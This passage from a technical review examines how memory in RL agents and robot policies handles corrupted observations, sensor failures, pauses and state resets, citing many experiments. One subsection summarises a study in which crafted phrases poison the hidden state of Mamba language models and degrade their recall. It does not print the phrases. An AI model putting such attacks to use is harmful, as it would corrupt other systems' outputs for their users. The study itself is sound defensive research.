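Wₙ is the network's output after scaling to a standard size, and P is a learned linear map. The first rule replaces the old summary and keeps the new one within a fixed size limit. The second adds to the old summary, so the limit grows with every write. The two agents performed about equally well over 500 steps, which involve about 15 writes, but a run of 4,000 steps involves about 125. By the end of a run that long in a single maze, the replacing agent still reached 26.6 goals per 500 steps, while the adding agent reached only 5.0. The adding agent's summaries had drifted steadily in one direction and become tens of times larger. Clearing them before each attempt prevented the decline, which shows that the stored content caused it.

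A bounded summary can still be wrong for a long time, because the network computes each new summary from the old one and may copy its mistakes. When the key and door moved, the replacing agent reached 9.4 doors per layout, compared with the GRU's 1.6, but it recovered in only about a third of the layouts. When the researchers gave it a summary from a different room, it tended to head for that room's key on its next attempt.

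The *delta rule* corrects individual items. In Zhao and colleagues' robot memory, DRAM, the matrix S links a key k, which describes part of an image, to a value v. For a single item, the update is

S̄ = γS, S′ = S̄ + βkᵀ(v − kS̄)

The factor γ decays the whole memory. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns for this key, and β sets how much of that difference to correct. Suppose the right value is 1, a strange frame has changed it to −3, β is 0.5, and γ is close to 1. The next four clean frames with the same key bring the stored value to about −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. A memory that only adds would keep the error of −4 indefinitely.

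The correction works only if later frames use the same key as the error. Content under other keys just decays, as in the linear recurrence. An error under a key that the robot never looks up again does no harm. Damage lasts when later frames lead the robot to look up a faulty item but never rewrite it, which can happen because DRAM computes its lookups and its keys separately. Correction can also cause damage, since a strange frame that shares a key with a useful cue can overwrite the cue.

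DRAM succeeded in 57.8% of trials across nine RMBench tasks, compared with 42.0% for Mem-0. It did worse than an earlier policy on only one task, Put Back Block, where it succeeded in 65% of trials and Mem-0 in 90%. Mem-0 stores the first image in a slot that later frames cannot overwrite. However, these tasks test memory, and none includes a corrupted frame. In the POPGym Arcade study, a related delta-rule design showed value smearing, as the other models did.

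### Contraction by design

None of these rules guarantees that the effect of an arbitrary image will fade. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, present a class of networks that does, because every network in it is contracting. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial on the subject, gives the update as

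x′ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, with w = σ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u)

Here x is the hidden state, u is the input and σ is a function such as tanh. The vector w appears on both sides of its equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step, hence the word "equilibrium".

The network contracts if a certain matrix built from its weights is *positive definite*, the matrix counterpart of being greater than zero. Training can guarantee this without checking it after every step, because XᵀX + εI is positive definite for any matrix X and any positive ε. Training adjusts X freely and computes the weights from the resulting matrix, so every network it produces is contracting. The distance that shrinks may weight some entries of the state more heavily than others, so the ordinary distance between two states can grow for a while first, as in the earlier example with two entries.

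The guarantee holds for every input, including images from a broken camera, as long as both copies receive the same inputs afterwards. Designers can also impose a *Lipschitz bound*, which limits how much the outputs can change for a given change in the inputs. Suppose the bound is 2 and one input is wrong by 5. The squared output errors then add up to at most (2 × 5)² = 100 over the whole run, so the output can be off by 1 or more on at most 100 steps.

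These networks can't contain a latch, however, and by Miller and Hardt's theorem, a network that contracts at a fixed minimum rate can do little more than one that sees only a window of recent inputs. This limitation matters little for some tasks. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a recurrent equilibrium network to control fast flight, where sensors continually provide new information about the aircraft's motion. But a robot that used such a network to remember one of two pads would gradually forget which one it was.

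A Lipschitz bound can also help in closed loop, where a disturbance changes the later inputs. If the controller at most doubles a disturbance and the aircraft's response feeds back at most 0.4 of the result, each trip around the loop leaves at most 0.8 of the disturbance, so it dies out. This argument needs a reliable limit on how strongly the surroundings respond. Such a limit is plausible for an aircraft close to steady flight, but not for a block at the edge of a table, where a slight difference in the push can determine whether it falls.

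## Are agents without a hidden state safer?

An agent that has no hidden state and acts only on the last k observations uses a bad frame as input to k successive decisions and none after that. At 50 frames per second, a ten-frame window drops the frame after 0.2 seconds, however strange it was. In a recurrent network, the frame's effect on the hidden state has no fixed end, even when the network's design guarantees that the effect shrinks over time.

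The time limit on a bad frame's influence holds only if the window contains nothing but raw observations. Suppose it also contains the agent's last ten actions, and a bad frame arrives at step 0. The frame can alter the action at step 9, and that action stays in the window until step 19, where it can alter further actions. The disturbance can pass from action to action for the rest of the episode. Some transformers also extend the limit because they store each layer's intermediate results instead of recomputing them from the raw frames. With two layers and a ten-frame window, this lets a frame affect a decision up to 18 steps later, instead of 9.

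The surroundings have no deadline either, which is why even Young and Pugeault's feed-forward walking agents could diverge after a tiny disturbance.

A longer window is also more likely to contain a corrupt frame. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, 1% of decisions based on a single frame involve a corrupt one, compared with about 10% for a ten-frame window and 63% for a 100-frame window.

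### When tracking fails

Memory exposes an agent to old errors, but it also lets the agent act when the current observation is missing. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) measures this benefit in simulated air hockey, where a robot arm defends a goal against a single shot. The arm receives the puck's position for 100 milliseconds while its mallet is locked in place, and then tracking fails for up to 400 milliseconds. During this blackout, the puck's position and its visibility flag both read zero.

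Fan and Obst built most of the shots in pairs. In each pair, the two pucks reach almost the same point when tracking fails, but they come from different directions and continue towards opposite sides of the goal. The agent's observations at that moment are bit-for-bit identical, so an agent without memory must respond to both shots the same way.

Fan and Obst compared a recurrent DreamerV3 agent with a feed-forward agent trained by PPO. With no blackout, the recurrent agent saved 99.6% of shots and the feed-forward agent saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, those rates fell to 96.9% and 33.3%. In a separate run, they cleared the recurrent agent's hidden state when tracking failed and changed nothing else. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, so nearly half of its saves depended on the contents of that state.

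DreamerV3 and PPO also learn differently, which could explain part of the gap in their results. Fan and Obst therefore trained smaller networks, called *students*, to imitate the recurrent agent. All the students had the same amount of training data and the same training procedure. At 400 milliseconds, the feed-forward student saved 44.4% of shots, a student with a window of ten puck readings saved 86.0%, a GRU student saved 97.8%, and a student with a linear recurrence saved 98.3%. The feed-forward student saved 50.9% of the paired shots, which is about what an agent can save if it has to treat both shots in a pair alike.

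Fan and Obst did not test a window of 25 readings, which would have covered the visible frames and the whole 400-millisecond blackout. Their result therefore shows that the agent needs a memory longer than the gap, but not that this memory must be a hidden state. A designer who chooses a window has to know in advance how long gaps can last.

The ten-reading student still saved 94.6% of the paired shots at 400 milliseconds, which is surprising because its window contained no puck position during the second half of the longest blackouts. One possible reason is that the mallet had already started towards the correct side, and the student could still observe the mallet. Fan and Obst could not determine whether this was why. If so, the arm's position acted as a memory, and it would have preserved a wrong early decision just as well as a right one.

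The linear student also weakens the case for accepting a memory that may never recover. At each step, each entry of its state keeps a fixed fraction of its old value, always below 1 in magnitude, and the initial settings gave the entries time constants between 40 milliseconds and 2 seconds. An entry with a 2-second time constant keeps 82% of its content through a 400-millisecond blackout and less than 1% after ten seconds. A network can therefore hold what it needs through a gap this short and still lose a bad frame within seconds. This decay doesn't fully guarantee recovery, however, because the student's previous command is one of its inputs, and a bad frame can change that command.

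Fan and Obst also added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres to the visible puck positions, without retraining the students. With a 400-millisecond blackout, the GRU's save rate fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, while the linear student's stayed at about 98%. With no blackout, the GRU lost 1.5 points. Small errors can grow while an agent relies on its memory of a moving puck. An agent that estimated the puck's speed from the first and last of the five visible frames, 80 milliseconds apart, would typically be wrong by about 90 millimetres per second, which adds an error of about 35 millimetres to the puck's predicted position by the end of the blackout. When the puck stays visible, the next reading corrects the estimate. The experiment does not show why the GRU suffered more than the linear student, and the students' ranking varied between conditions.

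Recurrent students had their own weakness before the final training. A pilot student with a mostly linear recurrence, trained only on the teacher's games, saved just 67.1% of shots even without a blackout, because its own actions led it into histories that the teacher never produced. After Fan and Obst recorded the students' games, labelled them with the teacher's actions and trained again, the same design saved 98.7%.

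*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated medical task. Memory helped little when the agent could observe everything, but recurrent agents clearly outperformed feed-forward ones when the number of healthy cells was hidden and the other readings were noisy.

### Sensors that flicker

These results favour recurrent agents, but Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues found in *When Sensors Fail* (2026) that a hidden state often helped little. They trained PPO agents with several kinds of network on four simulated running and walking tasks. The sensors were divided into three groups, and a whole group could fail at once. At each step, a working group failed with probability 55% and a failed group recovered with probability 90%. Single sensors also failed occasionally. Overall, each sensor worked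 about 61% of the time.

With all sensors working, the feed-forward network often earned the highest return. When sensors failed, every agent did worse, and the feed-forward network's return fell the most on average. GRUs and the other recurrent designs sometimes beat the feed-forward network slightly, but more often they had a larger share of very poor episodes. A transformer that read a window of recent observations and kept no hidden state had the best median return in all four tasks.

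Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network handles missing readings. A recurrent network has to process every input, including the missing ones, and may lose or distort the information in its hidden state. Attention can skip the gaps and use whichever earlier readings are available. They did not test this explanation directly. They also trained all the networks with the same settings, which may not have suited each design equally well.

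The transformer probably also benefited from how short the failures were. Although the study concerns persistent failures, a group with a 90% chance of recovering at each step is out for only 1.1 steps on average. A given group is out for three consecutive steps less than 0.4% of the time, so even a very short window nearly always contains a recent reading. In the air-hockey task, by contrast, the puck disappeared for up to 20 steps at 400 milliseconds, and the agent with the ten-reading window fell behind.

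The study also proves a limit on the expected loss for an agent that acts on the current observation alone:

expected loss ≤ (L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)) · Σᵢ dᵢ m̄ᵢ

Here dᵢ is the share of time that sensor i is down, and m̄ᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how strongly the agent's actions respond to its observations, and L_Q measures how strongly the action value responds to the action. If the product of L_Q and L_π is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and ten sensors with an average reading of 0.5 are each down 39% of the time, the limit is 19.5. The formula depends only on total downtime, so one long outage counts the same as many short ones. This works because each missing reading directly changes a single decision. In a recurrent agent, a missing reading can also change later decisions through the hidden state, which the proof doesn't cover.

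The agents had trained with the same kinds of failure they met in the test. They also received a signal that marked each missing reading, so a failed sensor never produced a strange value that looked genuine. The experiment therefore tests how well agents fill known gaps, and provides little evidence about whether they recover from an undetected error.

### Noise at every step

Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared four PPO agents. One was feed-forward, one had an LSTM, and the other two had the same designs but were trained with added noise. The agents were tested on balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car along a simulated highway, while random noise with standard deviation σ disturbed every observation.

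The table shows how much more the LSTM agent earned than the feed-forward agent when neither had trained with noise. Negative numbers mean the LSTM agent did worse.

| Noise level σ | Pole balancing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not given |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

The LSTM agent did worse than the feed-forward agent when noise was low and better when it was high. Between no noise and the highest level, the feed-forward agent's pole-balancing return fell from nearly 500 to about 160, while the LSTM agent's went from about 270 to about 290. Noise may have harmed the LSTM agent less partly because it had hardly learned the task in its 100,000 training steps and so had little performance to lose.

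Rodić's summary measure makes this problem worse, because it divides each agent's average return across the noise levels by its own return without noise. An agent that always earns 270 would score 1.0, while one whose return falls steadily from 500 to 160 would score 0.66, even though its average return is higher, at 330. The thesis is also inconsistent about which agent scored highest and whether the training noise was 0.1 or 0.2.

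Training with noise helped the feed-forward agent, which has no memory. At the highest noise level on the highway, it earned more than 18, compared with about 10 for the feed-forward agent trained on clean observations. The LSTM agent trained with noise did only slightly better.

Memory should help an agent cope with constant noise, since the agent can average several readings. Averaging ten independent readings of a fixed quantity reduces a typical error of 0.5 to about 0.16. But if one of the ten is wrong by 50, the average is wrong by about 5 until that reading drops out of it. An agent that uses only the latest reading would make one very bad decision and then recover. Good results under constant noise therefore don't show that an agent will handle a single strange observation well.

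### A hidden state for the length of a gap

A designer can also use a hidden state only while observations are missing. Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023), in *Lights out*, built a maze agent that computes a fresh hidden state from every observation it receives:

h = g(o)

When no observation arrives, an LSTM advances the state using only the agent's last action a:

h′ = f(h, a)

Each new observation completely replaces this agent's hidden state. A bad frame can therefore mislead the agent for one step if a good frame follows, or for the whole gap if observations stop immediately afterwards. By the time the next observation arrives, the agent may be in the wrong part of the maze.

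Ordonez and colleagues tested agents in a maze whose shortest route took 34 steps, with several blind areas along the way. The shortest path through the longest blind area took 8 steps. Agents that had practised predicting fewer than 4 steps ahead did not reach the goal within the time limit. One that had practised predicting 7 steps ahead came close to the shortest route. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and the agents were tested in the same maze they had trained in.

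The method works because each observation gives the agent's exact position, which is all it needs in a known maze. In the T-Maze, the first ordinary observation in the corridor would replace the state that held the cue. This agent avoids lasting contamination because it remembers only its latest observation and its own movements since then.

### Separate entries and crafted phrases

An agent can instead keep the past as separate entries, as a transformer does. A strange frame then adds an entry without changing the contents of earlier ones, but it can still divert the agent by drawing attention away from them. Suppose the useful entry has an attention weight of 90 before rescaling and all the others together have 10, so it supplies 90% of what the network reads. A strange entry with a weight of 900 reduces that share to 9%. Deleting the strange entry, or waiting until it leaves the window,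 restores the 90% exactly.

Storing observations in separate entries prevents new ones from overwriting old ones, but the network may still read the wrong entry. In the POPGym Arcade comparison, shuffling the opening also affected a transformer's later decisions.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* compares the two kinds of storage under deliberate attack. Each language model first read a summary of a scientific paper. Then came a short phrase crafted to disrupt the model's memory, followed by six unrelated summaries and true-or-false questions about the first one. The researchers scored each model by its skill above guessing:

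skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0.242 without a crafted phrase. Seven crafted phrases cut its score by 62% on average, to about 0.09. Its accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%, so the attack removed most of an already weak skill. The effect was statistically clear for five of the seven phrases. A reminder to concentrate on the first summary, placed just before the questions, limited the average loss to about 40%.

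SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, scored 1.0 without a crafted phrase and never less than 0.98 with one. But SmolLM3 had received extra training in following instructions and Mamba had not, so the models differed in more than storage. The researchers knew of no open Mamba model of that size with comparable training. Pythia, a transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training text as Mamba, was a closer match, but it scored only 0.033 without any attack. Its score had almost no room to fall, so it is too weak to serve as a control.

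The hybrid model Jamba provides some evidence that separate entries help. Seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers and the rest use attention. It scored almost 1.0 with and without the seven phrases, perhaps because the few attention layers could recover what the recurrent layers had lost. But Jamba is also much larger than the Mamba model and has had more training, so its attention layers may not be the only reason for its score.

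One phrase that the researchers optimised by computer reduced Jamba's score to zero. It also worked against Pythia, which has no recurrent layers, but the transformers trained to follow instructions resisted it. The researchers conclude that the phrase probably exploits a mixture of weaknesses and doesn't demonstrate a failure specific to recurrence.

These attacks show how badly a Mamba model can perform when someone chooses the input to harm it, but not how often an ordinary fault would have the same effect. None of the models was acting in an environment.

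### Pauses that count as work

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, November 2026) provides strong evidence that separate storage can fail without any attack. Zhang and An tested a published robot policy that keeps 32 past frames, sampled at equal intervals from the whole episode, each with a time stamp. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target between one and five times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same before each pick, so the robot needs its memory to stop at the right time.

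Zhang and An made the robot hold still twice, for five seconds each time. These pauses are what they call *null events*, which take time but change nothing that matters to the task. In the first task, successes fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes. In the second, where the robot carries a cube back and forth, they fell from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button before it had finished the required repetitions. In the first task, it still succeeded in all 16 episodes that required only one repetition, but in none of the 34 that required more.

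To test whether the interruption itself caused the failures, Zhang and An repeated the pauses but kept their frames out of the memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing. Success returned to 45 and 47 of 50. The arm paused in exactly the same way, so the failures came from what the memory held.

Each frame from a pause shows a familiar scene, but the sequence of frames is new because the training demonstrations contained almost no idle time. The robot worked at a steady pace in those demonstrations, and elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in the first task and 80% in the second. The policy had learned to use time instead of counting. When Zhang and An multiplied all the time stamps by 1.5, without any pause, success in the first task fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made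 extra repetitions.

Removing the time stamps did not solve the problem. For a policy trained without time stamps, successes still fell from 42 to 21 after two pauses in the first task, and from 47 to 14 in the second. This happened because pauses also fill some of the stored frames. After 300 steps of work and 200 steps of pause, about 12 of the 32 stored frames show the robot standing still. Filling 12 slots with motionless frames, without any real pause, cut successes in the first task from 42 to 24, while filling two slots did no harm.

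This memory stores frames separately, but it also has no fixed time by which an old frame must be dropped. It samples the whole episode, so frames from an early pause can remain in it until the end. Their share of the memory shrinks only as the episode gets longer. For a 200-step pause, that share falls from 40% after 300 steps of work to 25% after 600. The linear transformer's running sum dilutes a strange frame in much the same way.

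Pauses can also push out useful frames. Some tasks begin with a video of what the robot should do, and the video's frames share the 32 slots with everything that follows. In one such task, long pauses cut successes from 33 to 7 out of 50, and reserving the video's slots during the pause restored performance. The policy had lost its instructions because newer frames displaced them, which can happen without a hidden state.

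Zhang and An then tested other types of memory on the cube-picking task. The table shows successes out of 50 without a null event, with two 15-second pauses, and with two 5-second periods when the robot rolled its wrist back and forth.

| Memory | No null event | Pauses | Wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames at equal time intervals | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Image parts that changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
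| Selected key frames | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Written list of sub-goals | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Recurrent, with test-time training | 23 | 22 | 25 |
| None | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The recurrent memory's result barely changed, but this doesn't show that recurrent agents cope better with null events. The recurrent memory solved only 7 of the 34 episodes that required more than one repetition, compared with 31 for the frames at equal intervals. Most of its successes were episodes in which the robot could press the button at the first opportunity, where the policy without any memory also did well. Because the recurrent memory couldn't count repetitions, a pause had no count to disturb.

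The most robust memories recorded progress when the robot reached a sub-goal. The memory that stored the parts of the image that had changed filtered out much of a pause, but the wrist movements caused errors because they changed the image without changing the task. In these designs, the rule for what to store mattered more than whether the policy had a memory.

Two policies from other research groups, both of which add something to memory at every step, fit this account less well. On the cube-picking task, pauses reduced one policy's successes from 50 to 7. Pauses reduced the other's only from 50 to 47, although wrist movements reduced them to 38. In their tests of *RoboRAM*, Wang and colleagues found a related dependence on elapsed time when something outside the robot undid a completed step. Other memory policies tended to continue as if the step were still complete, and none succeeded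 in more than 12.4% of episodes on the RMBench tasks.

### Training on pauses or leaving them out

Training with pauses can prevent them from doing damage, but it can also make a policy worse when no pause occurs. Zhang and An inserted artificial pauses into the remembered history of 80% of the training samples. On the cube-picking task, pauses then no longer reduced the number of successes (24 without them and 25 with them), largely because the policy had stopped counting. An otherwise identical policy trained without artificial pauses succeeded 32 times when no pause occurred. On a separate set of episodes, also without pauses, the policy trained with artificial pauses succeeded 17 times and the other policy 45 times.

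Training with fewer and shorter artificial pauses preserved more of the policy's counting but did not help it handle pauses. On the cube-carrying task, the policy trained this way succeeded in 48 of 50 episodes without pauses and 12 of 50 with them. Zhang and An suggest, as a possible explanation, that the first policy had learned to count with the help of elapsed time and lost that help when pauses made time unreliable. The result is also a warning for recurrent agents, because training with faults can make an agent ignore a disturbance by making it ignore its memory.

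Changing what enters the memory worked better. Zhang and An's *event index* detects stretches in which the robot returns to an earlier position, nothing else in the scene has changed, and the robot has neither made nor broken contact with an object. It reduces each stretch to one frame and renumbers the time stamps. Without retraining, this raised the number of successes after two pauses from 17 to 34 of 50 on the cube-picking task and from 10 to 30 on the cube-carrying task. Leaving out all the pause frames gave 38 on both.

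The index can also discard real work. After placing a cube, the robot lifts its gripper and lowers it to the same cube, which looks like a return to an earlier state. In separate cube-picking episodes with no null events, the index reduced successes from 139 to 120 out of 150, and the robot sometimes performed an extra repetition. The index would also be wrong for any task that requires the robot to wait for a set time. The current version relies on information from the simulator, including an exact outline of the robot and noise-free contact forces.

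Separate storage makes it possible to remove a bad frame later, whereas a recurrent agent would have to keep the frame out before it changed the hidden state. A designer can also repair the stored memory from a record of past observations. In a test reported by *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, clearing a robot's memory bank led to 12 fewer successes, and rebuilding the bank from the full record of observations recovered all 12. That record would have to be sound, and the designer would still have to identify any bad frames in it.

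Frames from null events are hardest to identify when the events are many brief stops at irregular times, the kind Zhang and An consider most likely in practice. About seven such stops per episode reduced success on the cube-picking task from 47 to 20 out of 50. The event index kept between a third and a half of the frames from the stops, so it raised success only to 27, an improvement small enough to be chance. Dropping every frame in which nothing moved raised success to 30, while keeping all the frames from the stops out of memory restored it to 46.

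## What does clearing the hidden state cost?

A recurrent agent has no separate entry to delete, so the simplest way to remove a bad frame is to discard the whole hidden state. At step t, a program replaces hₜ₋₁ with the starting value h₀, usually zeros, and the network then carries on as usual:

hₜ = f(h₀, oₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(f(h₀, oₜ), oₜ₊₁)

No observation from before step t appears in these formulas, so clearing the hidden state removes the contamination at once, however large it was. It also removes everything useful that the agent had stored there.

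Suppose the robot with two pads and a camera that is right 80% of the time has seen "left" twice, which raised its belief in the left pad to 94%. A strange image then cuts that belief to 14%. A reset returns the belief to 50%. If the camera can still show which pad is correct, two more readings of "left" bring the belief back to 94%. Without the reset, they would bring it only to 72%.

If the block is already in the centre of the table, the robot will get no more readings, so after a reset it has to guess and will be correct 50% of the time. Without a reset, a contaminated robot would choose the right-hand pad, which is correct only 6% of the time, while a healthy robot would be correct 94% of the time. A reset therefore raises a contaminated robot's accuracy by 44 percentage points and lowers a healthy robot's by the same amount, so clearing the state here improves accuracy on average only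 if contamination is more likely than not.

The effect of clearing the hidden state also depends on timing. In the air-hockey task, Fan and Obst found that clearing it as tracking failed led to many fewer saves, while clearing it when the puck was visible had no effect.

### Zeros in the middle of a task

The robot in this example treats an empty memory as a lack of information, but a trained network may not. In training, a state of zeros often occurs only with the first observation of an episode, when the arm is in its starting position. A reset halfway through the task combines the same zeros with a half-finished scene, which can itself be an unfamiliar situation for the agent. The network may then act as if the task had just begun, or in some other way that is hard to predict from its normal behaviour.

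How unfamiliar a cleared hidden state is to an agent depends on how the agent was trained. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) trained LSTM controllers for simulated robots on 80-step segments of episodes. Each segment began with the hidden state saved when the robot had reached that point. The approach comes from Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, who studied the problem of outdated stored states in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. These controllers started from zeros only at the beginning of an episode. An agent whose training segments all started from zeros would have practised starting mid-task with an empty memory.

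### Worse than having no memory

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested how resets affect a robot policy with their DRAM memory module. They used LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer simulated manipulation tasks, and ran 30 episodes of each task per setting. They varied only the interval between resets and kept the trained weights the same.

| When the memory was cleared | Success rate |
|---|---|
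| Every 8, 32 or 128 frames | about 73–76% |
| Every 256 frames | 91.3% |
| Only between episodes | 99.0% |
| Policy without the memory module | 96.0% |

The policy without the module succeeded 96% of the time, so the current observation must contain nearly everything these tasks require. Missing information can therefore explain only a small part of the drop of more than 20 points. The rest probably comes from how the trained policy responds to an emptied memory.

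DRAM reads its memory before it stores the current frame, so every lookup just after a reset returns zeros. The policy had also learned to act using its memory, and it may have come to rely on it even for things that the image shows. The policy without the module never learned to rely on this memory.

Clearing the memory every 8 frames means about 16 times as many resets as clearing it every 128 frames, but the success rates were close. With 300 episodes per setting, a rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the differences within the 73–76% range could be due to chance. Perhaps one reset at a bad moment is enough to make an episode fail, and further resets add little harm. An interval of 256 frames also has no effect on episodes that end before the first reset.

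Zhao and colleagues caution that the results don't measure how far back the policy needs to remember. Each reset also changes the memory states the policy encounters later in the episode, so the test measures sensitivity to interruptions. The jump between 128 and 256 frames doesn't show that the policy needs 200 frames of history. The test also included no corrupted frames, so it measured the harm from resets but not their possible benefits.

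### Missing facts or an unfamiliar state?

*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) lets us estimate how much of the harm from clearing the hidden state comes from missing information. The researchers trained a model with a recurrent memory to choose a robot's next subgoal, such as which cup to lift. A separate policy with fixed weights and no memory then carries out the subgoal. The model sees the last eight frames directly, but anything older reaches it only through the recurrent state.

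Park and colleagues tested the system on the 16 simulated tasks of RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory, with 50 episodes per task. The system succeeded in 57.3% of episodes with its full memory. Success fell to 26.8% when they cleared the state before every decision and rebuilt it from only the last eight frames. In a direct comparison of the same 800 episodes, 259 succeeded only with the full memory and 18 only with the rebuilt state.

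Another model, trained with only the last eight frames, succeeded in 38.2% of episodes. At each decision, it had the same history as the model with the rebuilt state, but it did 11.4 points better. So of the 30.5 points lost, roughly 19 come from the missing history and 11 from using a network in a condition it had not trained for. A weaker version of the eight-frame model, trained without extra questions about past events, still reached 33.5%.

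This split is approximate because the models have different weights and may use the same frames differently. The 57.3% figure is also an average over three seeds, while the others come from single evaluation runs.

The table shows success rates for each type of task. The last column gives the rates when Park and colleagues replaced the state before every decision with the state from the corresponding point in a different episode of the same task.

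| Type of task | Full memory | Rebuilt from eight frames | Trained with eight frames only | Another episode's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting repetitions | 67.0% | 16.0% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Tracking hidden objects | 49.5% | 39.0% | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Recalling past events | 65.3% | 26.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Imitating a demonstration | 47.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| All tasks | 57.3% | 26.8% | 38.2% | 36.6% |

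The gap between the model with rebuilt memory and the model trained with eight frames is largest in the counting tasks, at 25.5 points, and absent in the tasks with hidden objects. A state built from eight frames may resemble the state near the start of a counting task, which would make the model keep repeating a step it had already finished. The model trained with eight frames could not have learned to rely on a count in this way, because it never had a longer memory. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

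Memory from another episode worked better overall than the rebuilt memory. Much of its content must have been wrong, but it came from the same stage of the task, so it could still give a rough idea of the robot's progress. That would explain why it helped most with counting. A state with some wrong content can therefore be more useful than a nearly empty one, and clearing a contaminated state may make the agent's behaviour worse.

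How much a reset hurts performance also depends on what the agent saw before it. Many of the RoboMME tasks begin with a demonstration video. In one test, Park and colleagues kept the video's frames out of the recurrent state, which is much like resetting it once when the video ends. Success in the imitation tasks fell from 47.5% to 10.5%. In another test, they stored the video but none of the frames that followed. Success in the imitation tasks barely changed, at 46.0%, but success in the counting tasks fell from 67.0% to 13.0%.

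### When the agent can learn the facts again

An older experiment shows that clearing the hidden state can also do little harm. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a robot hand with an LSTM controller that learned in simulations where physical properties, such as the cube's size and mass, varied from one simulation to the next. The controller did not receive these values, so it had to infer what it needed from how the cube moved.

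In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and the researchers cleared the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips. The controller eventually took roughly 4 seconds per flip, and the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than that. After a reset, the time per flip rose by much less than 1.6 seconds, then fell as the controller relearned the physics. The hand almost never failed after a reset, which the researchers attribute to the cube already being in a good position.

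The agent could easily replace this memory because every movement of the cube gave it new evidence about the cube's physical properties. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate the cube's size from the hidden state, and its estimates stopped improving after about five seconds of handling.

In another test, the researchers changed the physics partway through a trial without resetting the hidden state. The hand failed more often than after a reset. They suggest the controller kept making movements that suited the old physics. This result supports clearing an outdated memory, although the new physics may also have been harder to handle.

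When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, the hand adapted but never quite caught up with one that had a broken joint from the beginning. They suggest that the controller may have fixed some information in its hidden state that it could no longer revise, which would be a form of state contamination, or that it may have had less time to adapt. Clearing the state just after the joint broke could have helped distinguish these explanations, but they did not report such a test.

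Engwegen and colleagues found a similar recovery in simulated robots, whose controllers also have to infer properties of the body they are moving. They held the hidden states at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode. The robots moved poorly during that time, but afterwards their reward per step returned to its usual level. At step 100, the controllers' memory was empty even though the robots were already partway through a run, and this unfamiliar combination did no lasting harm on average. However, the published curves average over all the test robots, so they could hide a few that never recovered.

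### How often should an agent reset?

Clearing the state on a fixed schedule might be worthwhile if the agent loses little reward from each reset and contamination lasts. The following model illustrates the trade-off with hypothetical values. Suppose the agent loses c in reward after each reset while it relearns its situation. Contamination occurs with probability p at each step and then reduces reward by d per step until the next reset.

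If the agent resets every N steps, contamination strikes within an interval with probability of about pN. On average it strikes halfway through, so it lasts N/2 steps and costs dN/2. Adding the cost of the reset and dividing by N gives the expected cost per step:

cost(N) = c/N + pdN/2

Frequent resets make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

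N* = √(2c/(pd))

With c = 20, p = 0.0001 and d = 0.5, the best interval is about 894 steps. The table shows the expected costs per 1,000 steps.

| Steps between resets | Cost of resets | Cost of contamination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2.5 | 202.5 |
| 300 | 66.7 | 7.5 | 74.2 |
| 900 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 44.7 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Most agents already start each episode with a fresh state, so the designer has to decide whether to add a reset during the episode. Without one, contamination costs pdT²/2 on average over an episode of T steps. A single reset halfway through reduces this to pdT²/4 but adds c, so it pays only if

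T > 2√(c/(pd))

With the same numbers, an episode must be longer than about 1,265 steps for a reset to be worthwhile. This is longer than the best interval between resets, 894 steps, because a reset near the end of an episode has little time to make up for the harm it does. In a 1,000-step episode, for example, a reset at step 894 could protect only the last 106 steps.

The model assumes that contamination is rare, equally likely at every step, and confined to the hidden state. It also assumes that the damage lasts until the next reset. If the damage instead ended by itself after 100 steps, a reset could help only when contamination had occurred within the previous 100 steps. Each reset would then prevent an average loss of about 0.25 while causing a loss of 20. Regular resets therefore make sense only if the damage lasts a long time or contamination is very frequent.

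None of the experiments in this section measured p or d, and the result is sensitive to both. If contamination were 100 times rarer, the best interval would be ten times longer, or about 8,944 steps.

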